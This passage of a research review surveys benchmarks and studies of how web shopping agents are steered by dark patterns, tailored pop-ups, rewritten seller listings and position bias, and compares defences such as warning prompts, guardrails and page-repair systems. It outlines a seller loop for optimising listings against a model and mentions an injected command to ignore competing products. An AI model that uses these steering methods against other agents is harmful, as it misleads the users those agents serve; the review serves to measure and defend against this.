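| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% |

The gap between agents and people is widest for social proof. Sneaking worked on people more than half the time, and on o3 about as often.

Cuvin and colleagues found three common failures in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents ignored the pattern, such as one whose reasoning never mentioned a donation that had appeared in the basket. Others trusted the page's claims. One agent, choosing between two air fryers that both cost $882.90, picked the one with a crossed-out price of $1,669.99. Others reasoned badly about a trick they had recognized. One agent had to answer whether the user would "oppose not allowing" a site to share personal information. It called the question deceptive and worked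 out that the phrase meant "allow", but then answered yes to protect the user's privacy.

Larger models did worse. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The patterns took effect in 38.5% of attempts by the smallest version, which has 3 billion parameters, and in 73.7% of attempts by the largest, which has 72 billion. (An appendix puts the smallest at 43.8%.)

More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the rate from 37.6% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 71.2% with 16,384. In one task, the model with 256 tokens dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later took it as a possible clue to quality and bought the promoted model. Reasoning made little difference for o3, with rates of 67.2% at low effort, 68.0% at medium and 70.2% at high.

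### TrickyArena and several patterns at once

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, which consists of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. The researchers can switch on its 14 dark patterns separately or together. Software records every click and keystroke and checks them against fixed conditions. For example, an agent falls for an automatically added warranty if it checks out without removing the warranty.

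Six agents, all using GPT-4o, ran three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single deceptive pattern. The patterns took effect 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. The table splits each agent's runs by whether the agent completed the task and whether the pattern took effect.

| Agent | Completed, avoided | Completed, caught | Failed, caught | Failed, avoided |
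|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 15.9% | 40.5% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Browser-Use | 13.6% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 16.3% | 29.5% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 12.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 17.9% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 21.6% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 66.3% |

How often the patterns took effect depended on the model as well as the software around it. Across three of the agents, they took effect an average of 51.3% of the time with GPT-4o, 53.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

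Ersoy and colleagues also tested 79 combinations with two, three or four patterns active. Agents completed fewer tasks as the number of patterns grew, and some patterns that had never worked alone became effective. Browser-Use, for example, ignored a political advertisement on the news site when it was the only pattern. With three obstructive pop-ups also active, the agent opened several at once, kept trying to click on elements behind them and hit the advertisement's "donate now" button. Tests of single patterns may therefore understate the risk on real sites, many of which use several.

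### Why SusBench put agents level with people

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no clear difference between agents and people in how often they avoided dark patterns. They inserted 123 designs, covering nine types of dark pattern, into live pages on 55 sites, including Amazon and Starbucks. The 29 human participants avoided the patterns 67.5% of the time, and the five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. Of the human participants, 25 thought the designs came from the sites themselves.

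A group of 29 young, well-educated, regular online shoppers is too small to show that agents and people are equally resistant. But people fell for about a third of the deceptive patterns in both SusBench and DECEPTICON, so the two studies differ mainly in their results for agents.

Part of the difference between SusBench and DECEPTICON comes from their choice of tasks. In one SusBench example, fake social proof appears beside the buttons "Start free trial" and "No, thanks". An agent that came to buy something else has no reason to want a trial, and agents avoided this type of deception at least 92% of the time. In DECEPTICON, popularity messages can favour one product while the agent is trying to choose the best, so they seem relevant to the task. SusBench also includes types that most people and agents fail to avoid. To avoid hidden information, for example, a visitor has to click a line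 of text that reveals an extra fee. People did so 17.6% of the time and agents between 8% and 15%.

The software that runs the model also affects the results. DECEPTICON's patterns took effect in 68.3% of attempts when Claude Sonnet 4 ran in a program called Magnitude, and in 46.6% when it ran in Anthropic's own computer-use software, though the second figure comes from a sample of only 60.

Guo and colleagues found that an agent's software can help it avoid one deceptive pattern but make it more likely to fall for another. Browser-Use reads the page's code as well as screenshots, so it could find close buttons that were hard to see. It avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 65.5% for agents that used only screenshots. But it sometimes separated a fake button from the small "Advertisement" label above it. With two of the three models tested, it avoided fewer than half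 of the disguised advertisements, compared with 83.9% for the screenshot agents.

The choice of tasks is probably the main cause of the gap, because the difference in scoring doesn't explain it. SusBench leaves out the 6% to 13% of attempts in which an agent never responded to the pattern, while DECEPTICON counts every attempt. Scoring DECEPTICON as SusBench does would raise its agents' rates and widen the gap.

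### Are more capable agents easier to steer?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to deceptive patterns, and Ersoy and colleagues found that the agents that completed the most tasks also fell for them most often. This may be partly because weak agents fail before they reach the pattern. An agent stuck on the first page can't fall for a warranty that appears at the checkout. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which weak agents failed the task and avoided the pattern. In most of them, the agent stalled at an obstacle or gave up before reaching the pattern, and only a few agents avoided it on purpose.

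DECEPTICON's own figures allow a rough correction. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that reached the goal and $d$ the share in which the pattern took effect. The attempts that did at least one of these make up no more than $s + d$ of the total, and no more than all of it. Among them, the pattern took effect in at least this share:

$$\frac{d}{\min(s+d,\;1)}$$

The minimum is 77% ($0.385 / 0.502$) for the smallest Qwen model, which reached the goal in 11.7% of attempts, and 74% for the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is 70% with the small reasoning allowance and 73% with the large one. The true values could still differ, but the steep rise with model size and reasoning is gone.

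Results for eight more agents, listed in an appendix, are consistent with this. They include a failure rate that appears to count attempts with neither outcome. Depending on the agent, the patterns took effect in 23% to 65% of all attempts, or 64% to 78% when failures are excluded.

In an extreme case reported in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), deceptive elements steered a small Qwen model in only 2.0% of tasks, but the model completed only 6.5% of the tasks.

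TrickyArena's results don't fit this explanation as neatly. Browser-Use fell for the deceptive pattern in 77% of the runs it completed, compared with 22% to 31% for the three weakest agents. The weaker agents may only be able to complete tasks whose patterns are easiest to avoid. Users want an agent that completes the task and avoids the pattern. Every agent did both in only 13% to 22% of runs, and more skilled agents did hardly any better than weaker ones.

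*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* avoids the problem by scoring only the runs that reached the trap. Its framework, WebDecept, adds deceptive elements to a simulated shop. With a brief warning in their instructions, GPT-4o clicked on a promotional pop-up in 53% of these runs, the newer GPT-5.1 in none, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also newer than GPT-4o, in 62%. But all three went ahead every time the shop added an unrequested item to the basket or inflated the total by 20%. GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting interruptions, but no better at noticing changes that didn't interrupt the purchase.

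### Results from 2026 models

The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task has one best product, and agents attempt the task with and without eight common sales practices, including sponsored placement, late fees and scarcity messages. All the prices and product details are true, and the agent can find them before buying, so some of the practices are ordinary marketing rather than deception.

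Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the sales practices and 17.3% with them. The rate for the strongest agent, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.6-Sol resist the practices in CAVEAT's general shop. With the practices on, it found the best product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. With them off, it found the best product every time even at low effort, so the gain reflects better resistance rather than greater ability to solve the tasks.

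GPT-4o and GPT-5 never bought the best product in that shop when the practices were on, but this is weaker evidence about steering because CAVEAT gives an agent that fails for any other reason the same score as one that was misled. This biases its score in the opposite direction from DECEPTICON's.

Even the strongest model struggled when a good choice required a long search. In a shop with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best one in 90.0% of attempts without the sales practices. With them, it failed in all 50 attempts and never went past the first page. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. The agent then looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

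In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) reran TrickyArena with GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A single deceptive pattern took effect in 29.5% of cases, and when there were several patterns, at least one took effect in 54.4%. The agent completed the task and avoided the trap in 60.2% of single-pattern cases, far above the 13% to 22% in the original study, although the agent software also differed. In CAVEAT's general shop, Luna at low effort never bought the best product when the sales practices were on. Newer models seem to resist obvious traps better, but a good TrickyArena score is weak evidence of how well a model will choose among many products.

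### Warnings, guardrails and repairs

The simplest defence is to describe dark patterns in the agent's instructions. In DECEPTICON, this lowered the average rate for four models from 74.7% to 62.7%. Using a guardrail, a second model that checks for dark patterns and generates instructions for the agent on what to avoid, lowered the rate to 46.1%. Both defences helped most against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see.

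The guardrail result is optimistic because Cuvin and colleagues assumed perfect detection, so the agent always got the advice for the right category. When they tested detection separately, the models correctly identified a pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks. The advice was also crude. An agent facing an urgency message had to pick a different item, even if the item with the countdown was the best one.

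Detailed rules don't fully protect agents either. Ersoy and colleagues gave agents explicit instructions for avoiding a specific deceptive pattern, but the pattern still worked 43.0% of the time in a small test. In WebDecept, rules requiring GPT-5.1 to check its basket reduced purchases with unwanted items from 100% to 11% of runs that reached the trap. Task completion also fell, from 53% to 9%, because the rules required the agent to stop rather than remove the item. The agent was also supposed to check the total, but it still paid the 20% surcharge every time.

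Yang and colleagues' defence, Veer, repairs the page. Before each of the agent's actions, Veer predicts what the action would do given the current state of the site. If clicking "Pay" would also buy a warranty, Veer plans how to remove the warranty, carries out the steps, checks that each one worked and returns control to the agent. The table shows results on TrickyArena with GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Defence | One pattern: took effect | One pattern: completed and avoided | Several patterns: took effect | Several patterns: completed and avoided |
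|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 60.2% | 54.4% | 38.2% |
| Warning prompt | 17.0% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| Guardrail | 27.3% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| Veer | 4.5% | 85.2% | 14.7% | 67.6% |

Repairing the page matters more than detecting the deceptive pattern. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block harmful actions instead of fixing the page, task completion with one pattern fell from 86.4% to 51.1%.

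Zhang and colleagues trained a model to check each click. Their system, DUDE, penalizes the checker ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for rejecting a legitimate one. It also writes a summary of past mistakes for the checker to use. With one agent, the share of tasks in which the agent was deceived fell from 23.5% to 1.5%, and success rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller checker, deception fell to zero, but success dropped to 35.5%.

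DUDE may not transfer well to new sites. When Yang and colleagues tried a version of it on TrickyArena, deceptive patterns took effect in 30 of 88 cases, compared with 26 for the unprotected agent.

Better shopping procedures can also help agents resist steering that involves no false information. Li and colleagues had agents write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave them a tool for checking whether they had searched widely enough to buy. With these changes, GPT-5.6-Terra bought the best product 66.7% of the time, up from 11.7%. Similar advice in a prompt raised the rate to only 30.0%, even though the agent took almost as many steps.

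### Fixed traps and tailored ones

None of these benchmarks includes a site that adapts its design to what steers agents. DECEPTICON's generator can revise a pattern based on an agent's attempt at the task, but Cuvin and colleagues ran it for only one round to avoid fitting the patterns to a particular agent. Li and colleagues leave the study of platforms that adapt to agents to future work.

The closest evidence comes from WebDecept, in which a separate language model wrote pop-ups to match the user's goal. When the agents' instructions included only a brief warning, the tailored text raised the click rate from 53% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 58% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with detailed safety rules, Claude clicked 89% of the time. GPT-5.1 was barely affected, with a click rate of 2%.

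A real shop would have to infer the user's goal from the agent's searches. On the other hand, the model that wrote the WebDecept pop-ups wasn't shown how the agents responded. A shop running A/B tests could see which messages agents clicked and keep the most effective ones, so fixed benchmarks may underestimate how well such a shop could steer agents.

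## Sellers who rewrite their listings for agent buyers

Independent sellers can't redesign a marketplace's checkout, but they control their own titles, images and descriptions. If agents do some of the buying, a seller can adapt that text to them in a loop:

1. Find out which listings agents choose. A seller rarely knows which customers are agents, but can show a language model a page of competing kettles and ask which one it would buy.
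2. Rewrite the description, perhaps with another model's help.
3. Measure sales of the new version, on the live site or by asking the first model again.
4. Keep the better version and repeat.

A live test of an Amazon listing takes weeks, but a seller who tests the listing on a model can run hundreds of trial purchases without waiting for customers.

Search engine optimization also adapts text to a machine, but as Frey and Ethayarajh point out, it only affects how information reaches people, who still make the final decision. A shopping agent both reads the listing and decides what to buy.

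Rewriting a description also differs from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model, such as an invisible command to ignore every other kettle. An injection acts directly on the model and often takes away some of its options, while a rewritten description leaves all the other kettles available. In an example from Frey and Ethayarajh, a seller adds the phrase "high customer satisfaction", which may have little effect on a person already looking at the reviews but can sway an agent.

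### What moves an agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mock shop called ACES to measure what agents respond to. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and picks one that would suit a typical person. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The October 2025 version of the paper reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

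For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages with the products in random positions. They also attached tags such as "Sponsored" at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a model in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$, and the agent chooses it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The score adds up the effects of position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. For Claude, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies $e^{U_j}$ by about 2.89. A product that Claude would otherwise choose 10% of the time then reaches

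$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.89}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 2.89} \approx 24\%$$

The same tag raises a 10% chance to 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowers a 10% chance to 8–9%, but advertising can still pay if it buys a better place on the page.

All three models showed position bias, a tendency to choose a product because of where it appears. With eight identical products, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The table shows the selection rates that the estimates imply.

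| Model | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. If that holds for kettles, a $38 kettle in the top row would do about as well as an identical $19 one directly below it. With Gemini, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%.

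The agents also favored lower prices and higher ratings. A 1% higher price lowered a product's chance of being chosen by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers. Raising the average rating by 0.1 increased a 10% chance to between 15% and 20%. But when the only difference between listings was that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed to 15.1% of the time.

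Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. The bias also remained when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how they read images.

In a later poster for the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report similar patterns for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. More reasoning may weaken position bias, since Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort.

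### Shared tastes and sudden changes of taste

The models favoured different products. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. In some categories, demand concentrated on a few products, and none of the models chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. Human shoppers have varied tastes, so a less popular product still gets some sales. If millions of people delegate to the same model without stating a preference, a product that the model never picks could lose all of those customers at once.

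An update can also change which products a model selects. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares for the same products shifted substantially, and the model's position bias switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had tuned a description to the preview version would have had to test it again.

ACES can't forecast real market shares. Its agents see one page, can't open product pages and know nothing about the user, and the experiments have no human comparison group. A user who asks for a quiet kettle under 40 dollars gives the agent other criteria for choosing. Random assignment still makes ACES good evidence that position, tags and ratings caused the differences in choice on that page.

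### What one rewritten description achieved

Allouah and colleagues also tested the seller's side. For each category and buyer model, they ran 200 trials with the products in shuffled positions and recorded each product's market share. They then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. A second model, acting for the seller, received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. It rewrote the description to appeal to the buyer model, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, the researchers repeated the same 200 trials with the new text.

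The rewritten product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In three quarters of the 24 combinations of category and model, the change was not statistically significant. The other six combinations showed large gains:

| Buyer model | Product | Gain in market share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | phone cover | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | toilet paper | 15.4 |
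| GPT-4.1 | mousepad | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | office lamp | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | phone cover | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | toothpaste | 9.0 |

Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so it is unlikely to explain all six. The experiment could reliably detect only large gains, so the other 18 results don't show that rewriting had no effect. With 200 trials before and 200 after, a rise from 20% to 25% gives a $z$ of only about 1.2, well below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

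The seller model had one attempt. If each rewrite had an independent 25% chance of a large gain, a seller who tried four would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because some products may have little left to gain from better wording. Allouah and colleagues leave repeated rewriting and simultaneous rewriting by several sellers to future work. Competing sellers can't all gain market share, because their shares add up to 100%.

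### Measuring how useful a text is to a machine

ACES shows that sellers could influence agents by rewriting their listings. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs that listings on a real marketplace had already changed in ways that matter to agents. They chose Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, partly because it was the first platform whose products people could buy directly in ChatGPT.

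Their measure is usable information, which is how much a text helps a particular kind of reader predict something. Encrypting a description destroys none of its information in the classical sense, but a reader without the key can no longer use it. For a given family of models, the usable information in a listing is

$$I = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

Both terms measure uncertainty about whether an agent selects a listing. $H_{\text{without}}$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$ for the model in the family that best predicts the decision without access to the listing, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the agent's actual decision. $H_{\text{with}}$ is the same average for the model that predicts best when given the listing.

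Suppose the agent selects half of all listings. Without the text, a model predicting the agent's decisions gives each one a probability of 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the text lets the model give the right decision a probability of 80%, 0.32 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text contained 0.68 usable bits. If the model could predict perfectly from the text, the text would contain 1 usable bit, the maximum.

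Wording can add usable information, making an agent's decisions easier to predict, without making the agent favor the product. On Etsy, "junk" made decisions more predictable because it signalled low value, which made rejection easier to foresee. "Scarce" also made them more predictable, by highlighting rarity. Many warm, positive words made decisions less predictable.

### Six million Etsy listings

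The Etsy data comprises 1.06 million listings created before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 5.0 million created afterwards. The analysis had four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini, standing in for the version of ChatGPT that most consumers use, read a sample of listings from each period and decided whether to select each one. Its instructions told it to be very selective.
2. Frey and Ethayarajh balanced the samples so that half the decisions in each period were selections.
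3. They trained two copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for each period. One learned to predict the decisions from the text, and the other had to predict them without it.
4. They compared the two copies' predictions on listings held back from training.

Usable information rose from 0.645 bits before ChatGPT to 0.788 bits afterwards, closing just over 40% of the gap to the maximum of 1 bit. The probability the model typically gave to the right decision rose from about 78% to 86%. This comparison used about 20,000 held-back listings, sampled and balanced from a pool of six million.

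The timing fits an effect of ChatGPT. The measure was roughly flat from 2019 until September 2022. It was 0.110 bits higher in the first half of 2023, 0.054 higher in the first half of 2024 and 0.120 higher in the first half of 2025. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have given up after 2023 because earlier models relied on old training data, so rewriting a listing had no effect on them. ChatGPT Search, which can read live listings, came out in October 2024. This explanation is a guess about sellers' motives, and the margins of error are wide enough that the 2024 dip is itself uncertain.

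As a placebo test, the same analysis was run on drug descriptions from DailyMed, a US government database, and showed no detectable change. Manufacturers write these descriptions to official templates and have little freedom to adapt them. The result counts against a general trend over time or a fault in the method as the explanation for the increase on Etsy. That increase was above average for electronics but absent for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike the use of AI.

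### Whether people noticed, and whether it paid

Better listings would help people as well as machines. To test whether the later listings did, Frey and Ethayarajh asked paid volunteers to read listings from both periods, decide on each one and estimate how well another person could predict their decision from the listing. The later listings contained 0.015 fewer bits of human-usable information, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.044 fewer to 0.014 more. People therefore seem to have gained little or nothing from the change. The human and machine measures aren't fully comparable, though, because the machine measure uses a trained model's actual predictions rather than people's estimates of their own predictability.

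Etsy doesn't appear to have become worse for human buyers either. Yearly spending per active buyer stayed between about $117 and $136 from 2020 to 2025, and repeat buyers remained just under half of the total.

The data doesn't include sales for each listing, so Frey and Ethayarajh used the number of reviews as a rough proxy. Among listings from after ChatGPT's release that the agent would select, each additional bit of usable information was associated with 81.9% more reviews. The figure fell to 15.5% when they compared listings within the same shop and accounted for their age. The average rise in usable information was only 0.143 bits, which at that rate corresponds to about 2% more reviews. Among earlier listings that the agent would select, more usable information was associated with fewer reviews.

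None of this shows that agents caused the additional sales. A skilled seller might write precise descriptions and also take better photographs, answer messages faster and choose more popular products. Comparing listings within a shop removes some of these differences, but sellers still tend to put more effort into their most promising items.

The change over time has other possible explanations. The median listing grew from 123 words to 245, and the later listings came from shops with fewer reviews. Controlling for length, price, reviews, ratings and discounts reduced the increase from 0.143 bits to 0.117, so these factors explain only a small part of it. The data is also a snapshot from November 2025, so it leaves out old listings that sellers had removed, which may differ from those still on the site. The flat trend before ChatGPT suggests that this matters little.

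The observational data is therefore strong evidence that Etsy listings changed in a way that makes agents' decisions easier to predict, but much weaker evidence that sellers were trying to influence agents. Some sellers may have used a chatbot only to judge how people would react to their text. Frey and Ethayarajh accept this limit, and their definition of a mecha-nudge includes unintended changes.

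### The objection that sellers simply used AI to write

Sellers could also have started writing their descriptions with ChatGPT. Language models may interpret text written by other language models more easily, so usable information could have risen without anyone adapting to agent buyers.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested this by having GPT-5-mini rephrase listings from before ChatGPT's release while keeping all the facts. Usable information rose by only 0.019 bits, less than a seventh of the main effect. They also ran a commercial AI-text detector on the later listings, which flagged fewer than 4% as mostly AI-written. That share hardly varied with how much usable information a listing contained.

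The rephrasing test is good evidence against an effect of AI style alone, but weaker evidence against an effect of AI help with content, because the model wasn't allowed to add anything. A seller who asks a chatbot to improve a thin description may get questions about materials and sizes, then write a longer listing that answers them. The detector might not flag that text, since the seller wrote much of it. A stronger test would have models expand old listings using facts supplied by their sellers, then measure the change again.

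### Evidence from AI search

Companies also rewrite their pages so that AI search tools will cite or recommend them, a practice that marketers call answer engine optimization. A Fortune commentary (2026) describes a study in which only 12% of the web addresses cited by AI tools were among Google's top ten results. A page that does well in ordinary search may therefore need different changes to reach an agent.

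The commentary's author, who has clients in this field, describes a robotics company whose visibility to agents rose by 94% in four months after it restructured its content. This is weaker evidence than the Etsy study. It comes from a single client, and the growth of AI search over the same months could explain some or all of the increase. Greater visibility also may not lead to more sales.

### When clearer text helps the buyer

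Suppose two kettles each cost 38 dollars, and the user wants one that holds at least 1.5 litres. If a seller adds the true capacity to a vague description, the agent can check the requirement and the user benefits. If the seller instead adds "a favourite in busy kitchens", the agent may choose that kettle without knowing whether it is large enough.

True statements can mislead too. Suppose both kettles hold 1.7 litres and the second is quieter and more durable, but only the first seller mentions the capacity. An agent that treats missing information as a failure will buy the worse kettle. It could avoid this by looking for the same facts about every product before comparing them.

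Frey and Ethayarajh build on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, which shows that a seller can steer even a buyer who reasons perfectly. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles, of which 30 are good, and an agent buys any kettle that is at least 50% likely to be good. If the agent can't tell them apart, it buys none. If the shop reveals the quality of each kettle, the agent buys the 30 good ones. But the shop can instead put a "selected" label on all 30 good kettles and 30 of the 70 bad ones. An agent that knows this rule will correctly give each labelled kettle a 50% chance of being good, and buy all 60. If users only break even on a kettle with a 50% chance of being good, they do no better on average than if the agent had bought nothing. Real agents usually don't know how a seller chose what to include in a listing, so they can do worse.

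Usable information measures how well a text predicts the agent's decision, whether or not that decision suits the user, so it can't separate helpful rewrites from harmful ones. Market share in ACES has the same limitation. A more informative test would rewrite the description of an inferior product in a shop with a known best choice, like those in CAVEAT, and count how often the agent still chooses the best product.

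The effect on users also depends on what competing sellers copy. Agents can compare kettles more easily if every seller starts listing capacity, noise and warranty terms. But if they all add "high customer satisfaction", the phrase no longer sets any kettle apart, and each seller has a reason to look for another phrase that does.

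## Ranking and recommender systems that learn from agents' choices

When an agent buys a kettle with a rewritten description, the marketplace records a sale, and its algorithm may rank the kettle higher for the next visitor. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, point out that for two decades the designers of recommender systems have assumed that people receive the recommendations and act on them. But an agent's clicks can enter the same logs as people's.

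### From a click to the next ranking

A typical system repeats four steps:

1. It shows a list and records which product stood at each position.
2. It records what the visitor clicked and bought.
3. It trains a model to predict clicks or purchases from the product and the visitor's history.
4. It sorts the next list by the model's predictions.

Clicks are a biased measure of quality, because visitors click more on products near the top. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) describes extensive research on correcting such biases. One common model assumes that visitors click only on products they look at:

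$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \, \gamma_i$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that a visitor looks at position $k$, and $\gamma_i$ is the probability that someone who looks at product $i$ clicks on it. Dividing a product's clicks by $\theta_k$ gives an estimate of its appeal.

Suppose two kettles are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who look at either one click on it. One is listed first, where everyone looks, and the other is listed fifth, where only 20% look. Out of 1,000 people, 100 click on the first-listed kettle and 20 click on the other. Dividing each count by the share of people who looked at that position (1 and 0.2) gives 100 for both, which matches their equal appeal.

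Agents may look further down the list than people do. If 600 of 1,000 agents look at the fifth position and 10% of those click, the fifth kettle gets 60 clicks. A system that still divides by 0.2, the share of people who look that far, gets 300, so the fifth kettle seems three times as appealing as the first. Even if agents make only a tenth of the visits, the fifth kettle's score comes out 20% too high. Agents that favoured the top of the page more than people do would cause the opposite error, and the system would overestimate the first kettle's appeal.

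The error affects the next list and the data that visitors produce from it. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites simulations in which repeated retraining amplified a recommender's bias towards popular items. It also describes studies that use language-model agents as stand-ins for human users. Because those agents are meant to behave like people, the studies provide little evidence about what happens when agents click differently from people.

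An agent's browsing can also distort the user's personal recommendations. While looking for a quiet kettle, an agent logged in to the user's account might open pages for several travel kettles and quickly rule them out. The shop's recommender may count those page views as a sign that the user likes travel kettles. This is an inference from how recommenders work, and no study in this report has measured it on a shopping site.

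### Which listings agents open and buy

Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people, so more of their clicks are likely to be on products they don't want. Like people, they were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller. They were least likely to open listings in the middle, which wasn't true of people.

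A correction based on human behaviour would therefore tend to overrate products near the bottom of the list when agents use the site. The human figures come from field data rather than from the same experiment, so differences in the products or the task could explain part of the gap.

More reasoning effort weakened the effect of position on the final choice, and it reduced the middle penalty in every model that had one. Allouah and colleagues found that position effects also differ between models and versions, so a shop would need to know an agent's model and settings to correct the agent's clicks for position.

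In lab experiments, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) found that people favour prominent products partly because searching further takes effort and partly because of what they believe they would gain from it. Randomizing the order for a short time doesn't separate these two causes, because people keep their old beliefs about what a high rank means. Searching takes AI agents less effort, which may explain why they search more widely, but they could still treat a high rank as a sign of quality.

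### Taking the first offer

Some agents will deal with sellers' agents instead of reading product pages. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and live music. The agent searches for businesses, messages some, receives proposals and pays for one.

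The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order of the replies mattered much more. The agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the advantage was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference.

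The bias toward the first offer doesn't harm the customer when the offers are equally good, but it does when a worse business replies faster. Another of the experiments suggests that this can happen. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a small share of the businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more businesses that are a poor match and then accept their early proposals.

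A ranking algorithm that learned from these sales could treat a seller's speed as a sign of quality. If three sellers offer the same kettle and the fastest gets 80% of the orders, a ranking by sales puts that seller first. More agents may then contact it, which adds to its lead. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, since their markets were static and neither the agents nor the marketplace learned from earlier sales.

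### Recommenders whose users are all agents

Two studies use data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* measured how well nine methods could predict which new forums an agent would post or comment in. The methods learned from nine weeks of activity and were tested on the tenth.

Recommending the most popular forums found, on average, 2.32% of an agent's new forums within ten suggestions. A method based on which forums share the same users found 2.36%. Matrix factorization, a standard method that learns a profile of each user, found only 1.53%.

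The profile method didn't do better with more data about an agent. Among agents with at least 100 interactions, it found 0.24% of new forums, compared with 0.84% for the shared-users method. The agents' descriptions of themselves were almost useless for prediction. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the gap between training and testing grew from one week to four, whereas predictions about people usually get worse as their tastes change.

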